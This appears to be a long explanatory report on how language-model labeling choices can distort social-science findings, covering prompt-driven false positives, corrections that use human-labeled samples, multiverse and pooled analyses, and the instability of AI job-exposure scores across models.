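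Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the clearest example. Given the reviews one at a time, it labeled none of them as AI-written under any of eight configurations, but given batches of ten, it labeled 11% to 13% as AI-written. Someone who wanted to report that AI was already writing peer reviews in 2020 could have gotten that result just by using batches.

Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories. They found 23 hacks among about 200 usable results in the review task and 44 among about 180 in the diary task. The standard for the diaries is low. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 could be due to chance. A one-sided significance test would require 59%, and only two results, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached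 that level. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, the risk of a significant false positive was about 1%, but producing one was still feasible.

The usual defense against p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data. This works badly with a model that is already available, because researchers can try prompts in private and register the one whose result they like. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers register a configuration and run it on the first suitable model released afterward. In their data, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

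About 74% of the hacks in the review task and 73% of those in the diary task failed on the next model. In a preregistered experiment, six of seven hacks failed. The diary figure is about what chance would produce, since only a quarter of all results counted as hacks. That hardly weakens the case for a second test, because the test is meant to remove lucky results. It would not help against a bias that the old and new models share.

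### Objections to the error rates

Card finds the evidence convincing overall, and agrees that researchers can get widely varying results by changing the model or prompt. He mainly doubts that the human labels should be treated as the truth. Many came from crowd workers, who may be less reliable than a leading model. If the model is right and the human label is wrong, the study counts a correct finding as an error.

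Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that critics often hold language models to a higher standard than older methods. Responding to an earlier study, they object to comparing several models with a single pool of human coders, because several pools might vary as much as the models do. The same objection applies here, since nobody knows how often a second team of coders would have overturned the first team's conclusions.

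This objection is serious for the 31%, but much less so for feasibility. If one reasonable choice of model and prompt gives a significant effect and another gives none, at least one of the results is misleading.

Using a significance threshold also inflates the count of wrong conclusions. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study records a missed effect, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates themselves differed. For GPT-4o, they differed significantly in 61% of the wrong conclusions, so nearly two-fifths of its errors may reflect only small differences that moved the p-value across the threshold. The count also leaves out some errors, because in 28% of the cases where GPT-4o led to the correct conclusion, its estimate still differed significantly from the human one.

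Card also questions the automatically generated hypotheses. Few researchers would ask whether texts containing a certain common word have a different tone from the rest, and the word itself may influence the model's label. He suspects that a large, well-known effect would be much harder to hide using good models and sensible prompts. He would have liked separate results for the random splits, in which there is no true difference and every significant result beyond the expected 5% must be an error. Those results would have measured false positives more cleanly than the reported average does.

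Another limitation is that Baumann and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma families, which much stronger models have since replaced. They also capped replies at 20 tokens, which left no room to reason before answering. Newer models may well have a lower risk. In Thomas and colleagues' review task, none of the five most recent models reached the 3% line under any configuration that produced usable answers. But in the diary task, GPT-5.5 crossed the 53% line in five of its seven usable configurations.

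The 31% is therefore best read as an estimate for models from 2024 and early 2025, used without checking their output against human labels. It would be a mistake to apply it to current models or to assume that progress has solved the problem. In the study, better models missed fewer effects, but the false positives barely changed.

### What published advice recommends and what human labels achieve

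Few researchers had been warned about this. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that tested language models on social science tasks or gave advice about using them. Many recommended automated labeling without rigorous checks, and only eight advised against it. They found only four that warned that labeling errors could distort later statistical conclusions. The review left out papers with fewer than three citations a year, so it describes the advice researchers were most likely to read.

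They then tested 21 remedies that use a human-labeled sample of 25 to 1,000 texts. The remedies combine three choices:

- **Which texts people label:** a random selection, those on which the model is least confident, or those where a second program expects errors.
- **How the analysis uses the labels:** on their own, mixed with the model's labels, or in a statistical correction that estimates the model's errors and adjusts the result for them.
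- **Which model supplies the other labels:** a random one, GPT-4o, or the one that does best on the human-labeled sample.

The second choice mattered most. Simply mixing human labels with the model's left the false-positive rate at 30% to 38%. With only 100 human labels, one of the corrections lowered it to about 5%, and so did analyzing those 100 labels alone. Using the human-labeled sample to choose the model reduced the overall risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. The method for selecting texts made little difference.

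Reducing false positives also means missing more real effects. Suppose 30% of texts in one group and 45% in another have a certain label. With 1,000 texts split evenly between the groups, a test would almost always detect the difference. With 100, it would do so only about a third of the time. The corrections also missed more effects than simple mixing did, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher. A sample of 100 labels therefore protects well against announcing a false discovery, but it is a poor basis for concluding that an effect does not exist.

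With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, which was better on average than any remedy that used a model. Baumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize human labels over more sophisticated models.

But the comparison favors the human labels. The 1,000 labels came from the same set that defined the correct conclusion, and in some tasks they could be up to 70% of that set, so they were bound to agree with the conclusion fairly well. A new team of coders would probably have done worse.

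Card was surprised that the corrections did no better than human labels alone, because in theory they usually should. He wonders whether a few unusual cases distort the average, and suggests breaking the results down by dataset, model and hypothesis. He also discusses a parallel study by Yang, Xu and colleagues, which found that in most of the studies it covered, one of these corrections became worthwhile only with about 800 to 1,000 human labels.

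## The case for using the scores with their error measured

Some researchers still use language-model scores but treat them as measurements whose error they can estimate. They either score the same items with several models and prompts and report how much the result changes, or have people label some of the items and use those labels to correct the result. The first method requires no human labels, but only the second can remove an error that all the models share, provided that the human labels are right.

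### Correcting a share with 200 human labels

Suppose a model reads 10,000 incident reports and marks 30% of them as severe. Researchers draw 200 of the reports at random and ask people to label them. Of these 200, the model marked 60 (30%) as severe and people marked 48 (24%). The model marked 16 reports that people did not, and missed four that they did. It therefore overstates the share by 6 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting this from the 30% for all 10,000 reports gives a corrected share of 24%.

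Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For a share or an average, the formula is:

corrected average = average model score over all items − average of (model score − human label) over the labeled sample

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They make no assumption about how accurate the model is, but they do assume that the labeled items come from the same population as the rest and that the model has not learned from those labels. Researchers should therefore avoid tuning a prompt on the same 200 reports they use for the correction.

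The human labels alone would also have given 24%, so the model only makes the estimate more precise here. Suppose the random sample had contained fewer severe reports, and the model had marked 27% of the sample as severe and people 21%. The human labels alone would then have given 21%, but the correction would still have given 30 − (27 − 21) = 24%.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. For the corrected share, it is:

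standard error = √(variance of the model's errors / number of labeled items + variance of the model's scores / number of all items)

A false positive counts as +1 and a miss as −1, so the variance of the errors is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The variance of the scores is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.0964/200 + 0.21/10,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. With the 200 human labels alone, it is √(0.24 × 0.76/200), or about 3.0 points. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 360 human labels alone.

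The uncorrected 30% is wrong, but it looks very precise because its standard error is only 0.5 points. If a regulator had to act whenever more than 25% of reports were severe, the uncorrected share would clearly require action. The corrected share is below 25%, but its 95% interval runs from 19.6% to 28.4%, so 200 labels are too few to tell whether the true share is above the threshold.

The gain in precision disappears if the model makes too many errors. A model with 20% false positives and 14% misses would also mark 30% of the reports, but the corrected share would have a standard error of 4.1 points, larger than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) presents a version of the method that gives poor predictions less weight, so they no longer make the result worse.

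### Why the sample has to be random

Suppose the model makes no errors on 8,000 short reports, but wrongly marks 800 of 2,000 long reports as severe and misses 200 that are. Researchers who label only short reports will find no errors and keep the 30% estimate. If they label only long ones, they will find that the model overstates the share by 30 points and wrongly lower the estimate to zero. A random sample contains long and short reports in roughly the right proportions.

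The chance of selection may differ between reports as long as the researchers know it. Suppose they label 150 long reports and 50 short ones, and find 45 more false positives than misses. Each long report had a 7.5% chance of selection, so the 45 represent 45/0.075 = 600 reports, or 6% of the collection. That again gives 24%. Dividing 45 by 200 would wrongly suggest an error of 22.5 points, because it ignores the chances of selection.

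Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, built this weighting into a method that they call design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with an adjusted one:

adjusted label = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

R is 1 if people labeled the item and 0 if they did not, and π is the item's chance of selection. In the simple random sample, π is 200/10,000 = 0.02, so each false positive gets an adjusted label of 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. That value makes no sense for a single report, but the average is right. The model's labels add up to 3,000, the 16 false positives subtract 800, and the four misses add 200, which leaves 2,400 out of 10,000.

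Researchers can then use the adjusted labels as the outcome in a regression. In the full method, the predicted label comes from a second program trained to predict the human labels from the language model's label and other information. This program makes predictions only for items it was not trained on. Every item must have some chance of being selected for human labeling, because weighting cannot reveal errors in a group that nobody sampled.

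In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, when labels were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested a correction that uses human labels on 18 real datasets. On one about misinformation, the uncorrected share was off by 9 percentage points, and its intervals almost never contained the true value. With 100 human labels, the corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a dataset about toxic language, where the model was right 57% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

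For labeling emotions, the uncorrected shares were closer to the truth than the corrected ones, with a typical error of 2.9 points compared with 3.2. But the uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. A correction based on few labels adds noise, and its main benefit is an interval that readers can trust.

### Correcting a regression

Ludwig and colleagues place these corrections in a wider econometric framework that separates two uses of language models. In a prediction problem, such as forecasting share prices from news, the main danger is that the model's training data included the outcome. They advise testing such forecasts on texts published after the model's training ended, and found that telling a model to ignore later information does not reliably work. In an estimation problem, the model's label stands in for something the researcher wants to measure, and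 Ludwig and colleagues conclude that a human-labeled sample is necessary.

A regression has the same weakness as a comparison of two averages, because errors that differ between groups do not cancel out. When the model's label is the outcome, Ludwig and colleagues express the bias this way:

uncorrected coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables

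To correct the coefficient, researchers regress the errors in the human-labeled sample on the same variables and subtract the result.

Ludwig and colleagues first showed how much the uncorrected results can vary. They asked five GPT models, with nine prompts each, whether financial headlines from 2019 were good or bad news for a company. They then related the answers to the company's share price. Changing the model or prompt changed the size of the relationship and sometimes its direction.

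They then tested the correction on congressional bills whose topics trained coders had already labeled. In each of 1,000 simulations per configuration, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. The corrected coefficients were nearly unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. They were also always more precise, on average, than coefficients from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 bills gave similar results.

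This result is more favorable than the one in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which tested 21 remedies and found that corrections did no better on average than human labels alone. The difference is probably because bills have fairly clear topics and their coders trained for a full academic quarter, whereas the other test covered 37 tasks, including some that the models did badly on. The simulations show that 125 to 250 labels can be enough, but researchers would be unwise to assume that so few will be enough for a new task.

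Correction also gives researchers less to gain from searching for a prompt that gives the result they want. Different models and prompts can otherwise estimate slightly different things, but after correction they all estimate the result that the human labelers would have produced, and differ mainly in precision.

### Running every defensible configuration

Even without trustworthy labels, researchers can still show how much a result depends on their choices. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this with a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the decisions that could have gone differently, finds reasonable alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis with every remaining combination. A specification curve then sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one.

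One of Linde and colleagues' examples was a study of whether German politicians on the left express more concern for others. The original study labeled sentences with DeepSeek-V3 because it agreed best with the human coders. Linde and colleagues ran 960 combinations, 288 with one of four other language models and the rest with older text classifiers. Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original. But Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the other methods, and most intervals included zero when the sample had only 300 sentences per party.

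The analysis also found that one model, Teuken, gave no usable label for more than half of the sentences in any configuration. Such failures were spread unevenly across the parties, so they could distort a comparison between parties just as wrong labels could. A study that reports only its final configuration would normally omit them.

The result depends heavily on which alternatives the researcher includes. Almost any finding would look robust across a million nearly identical configurations, or fragile if many bad ones were included. Linde and colleagues cite a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, most of them inferior according to a critic. They recommend a small set of important alternatives, chosen in advance and preferably checked by independent experts.

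The share of configurations that agree on a finding is therefore not the probability that the finding is true. Ludwig and colleagues ask what we would learn if 60% of configurations suggested a positive relationship and 40% a negative one. The finding would clearly depend on the configuration, but a majority vote would not show which answer is right.

### Pooling the estimates

Readers often want one number instead of a curve. Some researchers get one from a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data. His method fills in the missing values several times, analyzes each completed dataset, and combines the results. *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for repeated count outcomes using negative binomial margins* (2026) sets the formula out in full. With M models in place of M completed datasets, it becomes:

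pooled effect = average of the M effects

total variance = average squared standard error + (1 + 1/M) × variance between the M effects

Suppose three models score the same texts, and the resulting effects are −0.10, −0.02 and +0.03, each with a standard error of 0.02. The pooled effect is −0.03. The average squared standard error is 0.0004 and the variance between the effects is 0.0043, so the total variance is 0.0004 + 4/3 × 0.0043 = 0.0061. The pooled standard error is the square root of that, about 0.08. Disagreement between the models makes up about 93% of the total variance.

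A researcher who used only the first model would have reported an effect five times its standard error, but the pooled effect is well within one standard error of zero. Because there are only three models, Rubin's method also widens the 95% interval beyond the usual two standard errors, to between about −0.33 and +0.27.

The 93% figure describes this analysis and does not measure how unreliable the models are. If the study were smaller and each effect had a standard error of 0.10, the same disagreement would make up only 36% of the variance.

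Henseke and colleagues, who pooled the results of nine models for British jobs, call this use of the formula a heuristic. The usual justification requires the filled-in values to be random draws that reflect all of the researcher's uncertainty about the missing data. Researchers pick models from what vendors sell, and several may be derived from the same earlier model, so the models are not random draws from a defined population. If the third model in the example were a near-copy of the first and also gave −0.10, the pooled effect would move from −0.03 to −0.07 and the standard error would fall to 0.06, although the researcher would have learned almost nothing new. The interval therefore has no guaranteed probability of containing the true effect.

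*Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026) explains that even in ordinary missing-data problems, the formula can overstate or understate the variance when its assumptions fail. Pooling several runs of a single model would be worse than pooling several models. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that runs of a single model do not necessarily reflect the full uncertainty, so the intervals are likely to be too narrow. Henseke and colleagues report every model's estimate and the full range beside the pooled figure, which is good practice because readers can see whether one unusual model is responsible for the spread.

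### A protocol for strategy research

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, turned many of these ideas into rules for people who study companies. They first showed how unstable the scores can be, mostly by asking models which of two business plans was better. Changing the question moved the answers by 12 to 85 percentage points.

The largest shifts are less alarming than they sound. The 85-point gap is between a model answering as the founder and one answering as an environmental activist, and people in those roles would probably disagree too. The shift of 12 to 13 points came from asking a different question, which plan was better written instead of which was more likely to succeed.

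Other results are harder to excuse. Rearranging the prompt's clauses moved the answers by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a plan's backer moved them by about 13 points compared with an unknown backer. When GPT-4o received the same prompt 100 times, the probability it assigned to the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first plan every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second in 85% of its answers. But these results come from one pair of plans, so they cannot show how often such shifts would occur across a whole dataset, or whether they would change a finding.

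The protocol asks researchers to write a rubric with an example for every point on the scale, reword the prompt without changing its meaning, draw several answers per prompt, and repeat this with models from different families. Its budgets, in calls per item, are:

| What the model produces | Minimum (prompts × samples × models) | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 3 × 10 × 1 = 30 | 3–5 × 20 × 2 = 120–200 |
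| Scores on several criteria | 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 | 3–5 × 10–15 × 2 = 60–150 |
| Text, such as a quotation or summary | 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 | 3–4 × 10 × 2 = 60–80 |

Researchers combine the answers by majority vote or median, first within each prompt and then across prompts and models. If kappa between models is below 0.6, they should weight each model's answers by its estimated reliability. If kappa is below 0.4, people should review the items or the researchers should redesign the task. Researchers can check whether a model's scores have drifted by rerunning a fixed set of test items whenever the model changes.

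The minimum budgets include only one model, so they cannot show whether models disagree. They use most of the calls for repeated samples, which seems the wrong priority. In Sunkavalli's essay study, models' consistent tendencies to score particular essays higher or lower accounted for more of the variance than differences between runs did. Using the same 30 calls to test three prompts on two models, with five samples of each combination, would probably be more informative.

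For regressions, Camuffo and colleagues also recommend that experts label 5% to 10% of the collection, and that researchers report both the uncorrected and corrected results. A fixed percentage is a poor rule, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels. Five percent of 1,000 documents is only 50, while 5% of a million is 50,000, far more than most studies would need.

The protocol advises against relying on model labels in several situations:

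- decisions about individuals with serious consequences, such as hiring, performance reviews or medical diagnosis
- material that requires cultural understanding, or expertise that the model could not have learned
- concepts on which experts disagree for substantive reasons
- tasks where mistakes would cost more than the model saves

A strict reading of the third rule would exclude many of the scores that governments and risk analysts want, including scores for a job's exposure to AI. On a more practical reading, they can use such scores to see which assumptions matter, but should not treat the scores alone as a measurement.

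### What a sensitivity report must contain

A sensitivity analysis repeats the work under other defensible configurations and reports how far the result moves. The checklist from Camuffo and colleagues is long, but combining it with the advice from Linde and colleagues, Henseke and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues suggests a shorter minimum:

- the full configuration behind the main result, including the exact model version, the date and the complete prompt
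- the alternative configurations, why the researchers chose them, and whether they did so before seeing any results
- the final estimate under every configuration, with its standard error and the overall range, instead of only the agreement between scores
- the number of unusable replies, separately for each group that the study compares
- the spread between repeated runs of the main configuration
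- the size of the human-labeled sample, how the researchers selected it, how well the labelers agreed, and the result before and after correction, or a plain statement that no such sample exists
- for a result that feeds into a decision, whether any of the configurations would change that decision

Reports can easily leave out whether the variation in a score would change the decision. If a rule applies above 25%, a share that moves between 26% and 34% is unstable, but the rule would still apply throughout that range. The decision could be reversed if the share moved only between 24% and 26%.

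### Cost, shared bias and contested labels

Running more configurations multiplies the cost. For 10,000 short documents, the recommended number of calls for a single label is 1.2 to 2 million. At the price Messing paid for scoring chatbot responses, those calls would cost roughly $280 to $470, though long documents or leading models could make the cost many times higher. Researchers can reduce it by testing the alternative configurations on a random subset of the documents. Human labels are often the larger expense. At three minutes each, 200 labels take ten hours, and experts may charge much more than crowd workers. Cost is a good reason to keep the set of configurations small, but it hardly justifies having no human-labeled sample for a result that affects policy.

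Shared bias is a more serious problem for comparisons across models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not always identify which.

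Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. Similar results across models are therefore only weak evidence that the results are right. If the results vary widely, that is still strong evidence that they depend on the choice of model.

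Correction deals with shared bias only if the human labels are a sound standard. If a second team had marked 28% of the 200 incident reports as severe instead of 24%, the corrected share would have been 28%, and the standard error would not have reflected the disagreement. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the human labels. Where people disagree, researchers can have two teams label the sample independently and report the corrected result for each set of labels.

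Variation between prompts can help identify texts that are hard to code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave models 64 versions of a prompt and found that, for most of the models, answers varied most across the versions on texts that people also found hard to code. Part of the instability therefore comes from ambiguous texts or categories. Researchers could have people code those texts first, as long as they record the selection probabilities and give every other text some chance of selection.

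The remaining objection is that researchers can manipulate a sensitivity analysis by choosing what goes into it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had AI agents with opposing aims analyze the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare. They produced 4,392 different analyses, and they did not choose their methods at random. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country pushed results strongly toward a negative effect, while measuring it by new arrivals favored a positive one. A researcher could have supported either conclusion with a long and apparently robust list of results by including only one of the two measures.

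Publishing the texts and prompts guards against this better than preregistration does, because critics can then add configurations they think are missing.

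## Job-exposure scores: when changing the model changes the finding

Job-exposure scores are a good test of whether variation in scores changes a study's conclusions, because several teams have scored the same work with different models and repeated the same labor-market analysis with each set of scores. The finding often stayed the same, but sometimes it changed. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) obtained an estimate for US counties that was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's.

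### The 2023 rubric and its weights

Most of this research goes back to *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock released in 2023. It came from a team led by OpenAI. People and GPT-4 read descriptions of work from O*NET, the US database of occupations, and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They put each task in one of four categories:

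- **E0:** no meaningful exposure
- **E1:** a language model could halve the time on its own
- **E2:** it could do so only with additional software or integration
- **E3:** it could do so only if it could also work with images

An E1 task scores 1 and an E0 task scores 0. E2 and E3 tasks score δ, a weight that researchers usually set at 0.5. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks:

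occupation score = sum of (task's share of the job × task score)

Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks more weight than supplemental ones, while some later studies weight tasks by estimated working time. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. With a δ of 0.5, its score is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.4. The score would be 0.6 with a δ of 1 and 0.2 with a δ of 0. Because the rubric rates tasks only on possible time savings, a score of 0.4 does not mean that AI will take over 40% of the job.

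The number of jobs above a cutoff depends heavily on the weight δ. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) kept GPT-4's original labels and changed only δ. The number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 was 5.5 million with a δ of 0, 36.2 million with the usual δ of 0.5, and 74.1 million with a δ of 1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the choice of δ, because it depends on how much credit to give AI for software that nobody has built yet.

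Data might narrow the choice of weight a little, but so far they have not. Henseke and colleagues estimated which weight best fitted British workers' reports of using AI at work. The best-fitting weight was about 0.33 with scores from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but ranged from slightly below 0 to above 2 depending on the model.

### How the 2023 scores reached policy work

The best-known result of *GPTs are GPTs* is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% have at least half. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced how universities, AI companies, research organizations and governments built on the scores. They found that research on which workers need help often still uses the 2023 scores, while newer measures mostly circulate among researchers. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary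 Fund and the World Economic Forum also use task-based exposure measures, though not necessarily the 2023 scores.

Eloundou and colleagues warned that it was unclear whether jobs can be fully broken down into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if jobs cannot be broken down this way. The scores do not always come with such warnings. They also do not fit other countries well. A Danish study used them to choose which occupations to follow, but had to leave out those without a clear match between the US and international classifications. A British study had to assume that American and British occupations with matching codes involve the same work.

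The scores also describe the technology of early 2023. Current AI systems can use browsers and office software, so some tasks that needed extra software then may no longer need it. According to Mouchel and colleagues, researchers were still using the old scores in 2026 partly because nobody had designed the measurement to be repeated.

Even in 2023 there were signs that the choice of rater affected the scores. GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same label to 66% of 2,087 work activities, and Eloundou and colleagues reported that small changes to the prompt altered GPT-4's ratings.

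### The original rubric with newer models

Yin and colleagues had three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5) score the same tasks using the 2023 rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models, and their agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. GPT-4's agreement with people was not much higher, so some of the disagreement probably reflects how hard the question is.

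They then used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed over time in more and less exposed groups. With data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. With data on counties, whether the estimate was positive or negative depended on the model.

Part of the 2.4-fold range could come from differences in scale. Suppose model B's scores are always half of model A's. If employment falls by 2% for every 0.1 of exposure on A's scale, it falls by 4% for every 0.1 on B's. The second effect looks twice as large, although both sets of scores predict the same employment change for any given job.

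Differences in scale cannot explain the county result, because multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding a constant never turns a negative coefficient positive. The models must have ranked counties differently or produced different relative gaps between them. Lund and colleagues note that the models in this study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. An error in scoring a common occupation of this kind affects every county in proportion to how many people do that job there, so it would not necessarily average out.

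Depending on the set of scores used, a researcher would have reported either that exposed counties did worse or that there was no clear effect. This is a smaller disagreement than two significant results in opposite directions would be, because an insignificant positive estimate can still be compatible with a small negative effect.

### A follow-up with the same models

Ogut and Yin (2026) found more reassuring results for the same generation of models in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*. They compared GPT-4's original scores for 682 occupations with those from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The correlation between any two sets of scores was between 0.88 and 0.93.

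They put the scores on a common scale and related them to employment in a US census survey with 8.9 million observations from 2015 to 2024. All four models gave a significant negative estimate for the years after 2022, from −0.197 to −0.262. The largest was only 1.3 times the smallest. An older index, based on the abilities each job requires, gave an estimate in the same range.

Two other choices made a bigger difference. Replacing the language-model scores with a measure of how closely job descriptions match AI patents changed the estimate to +0.023, which was not significant. The patent measure hardly correlated with the others, so it probably measures something else. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 changed the overall estimate to +0.042, with a standard error of 0.114. Exposed occupations had gained jobs during the pandemic as professional work moved online, and the negative finding depended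 on including those years.

Ogut and Yin also combined the four language-model measures and the abilities index into a single estimate of −0.239. Their method lets each measure be a different, possibly curved, function of true exposure. They calculate that differences in curvature could change this estimate by only about 1.2%. That figure excludes any bias the measures share, because the method assumes that their errors are largely independent.

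### Nine models and the British workforce

Henseke and colleagues changed the rubric as well as the models. They asked nine models to rate 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or persuading people, in each of 25 groups of occupations, making 1,100 combinations. The nine were three Gemini models, five GPT models and GLM 5.2, released between 2024 and 2026.

The models had to judge whether AI could save a quarter of the time, where Eloundou and colleagues had required half. Instead of choosing one category, they assigned a probability to each of the four. Henseke and colleagues then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own job, using a national survey with 5,784 workers in 2023–24:

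job score = share of the job in E1 + 0.5 × (share in E2 + share in E3)

They measured how consistently the ratings ordered the 1,100 combinations when one part of the configuration changed. The coefficient in this table is the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which ignores constant gaps between raters:

| What changed | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Number of ratings averaged |
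|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
| Seed only, GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
| Version, OpenAI models | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Company | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |
| Version, Google models | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |

Changing the random seed had the least effect. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking of jobs about as much as switching between companies, so comparing one current model from each company could miss much of the variation.

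The order of jobs was still fairly similar across the panel. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%.

The average score varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. The share above the cutoff varied so much because most jobs had similar scores. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is close to the actual spread for some of the models, about 2% of jobs would score above 0.5 when the average was 0.29, and about 34% would when it was 0.46.

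Progress in AI does not explain the differences in average scores. The average from Google's models fell with each generation, from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29. The average from OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46, then returned to 0.35.

### A stable pay result and an unstable vacancy result

Henseke and colleagues converted the scores to percentile ranks and ran two labor-market analyses nine times each. One covered hourly pay for 279,709 employees from 2017 to early 2026, and the other covered online job adverts by occupation and local area. The table shows how pay and job adverts changed after ChatGPT's release in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Each figure compares an occupation at roughly the 80th percentile of exposure with one at the 30th, and −0.020 means a relative fall of about 2%.

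| Model | Hourly pay | New adverts | New adverts, controlling for telework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.020 | −0.147 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.021 | −0.176 | −0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.020 | −0.142 | 0.108 |
| GLM 5.2 | −0.020 | −0.105 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | −0.023 | −0.180 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.019 | −0.106 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.021 | −0.105 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.018 | −0.095 | 0.167 |
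| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.022 | −0.094 | 0.143 |
| All nine, pooled | −0.020 | −0.128 | 0.094 |

The pay and telework columns compare with 2022 as a whole, and the middle column with its third quarter.

The pay result hardly depends on the model. All nine estimates are negative and significant, and disagreement between models makes up only about 5% of the variance that Henseke and colleagues calculated with Rubin's formula. This consistency does not make the result evidence that AI affected pay, because the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been shrinking since before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT.

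Job adverts also fell in more exposed occupations under all nine models. But people also tend to be able to do those jobs from home, and demand for remote work was changing over the same period. When Henseke and colleagues allowed for this, seven models gave significant positive estimates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave small negative ones that were not significant. The pooled estimate, with a standard error of 0.069, was not distinguishable from zero. Someone who used only GPT-5.5 could have reported that adverts rose by about 18% in more exposed occupations, while someone who used only GPT-4o would have found no significant change.

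The telework control matters because it removes most of the variation that the models' scores share. Telework and exposure correlate at 0.82, so telework accounts for about 67% of the variation in exposure (0.82²). If 10% of the variation in a model's scores is specific to that model and unrelated to telework, that share rises to about 30% after controlling for telework (10 of the remaining 33 points).

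Disagreement between models accounts for 98% of the variance in the telework-adjusted result, but this is probably too high. The standard errors for adverts are calculated as if observations of the same occupation in different areas were independent, although the occupation's exposure score is the same everywhere and a shock can affect the whole occupation at once. The pay analysis does allow for such shocks. If each model's standard error were 0.05 instead of about 0.01, two of the seven positive results would no longer be significant. The models' share of the variance would fall to about 65%, though the choice of model would still be the largest source of uncertainty.

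The same problem affects many other studies. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that most research linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other economic changes. Researchers usually respond by adding controls, but controls that closely track exposure make the result depend more on the choice of model.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

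Yin and colleagues call exposure measures "highly fragile", while Henseke and colleagues conclude that the ranking of jobs is fairly reproducible. The studies asked their models different questions, and the difference in rubrics probably explains much of the disagreement.

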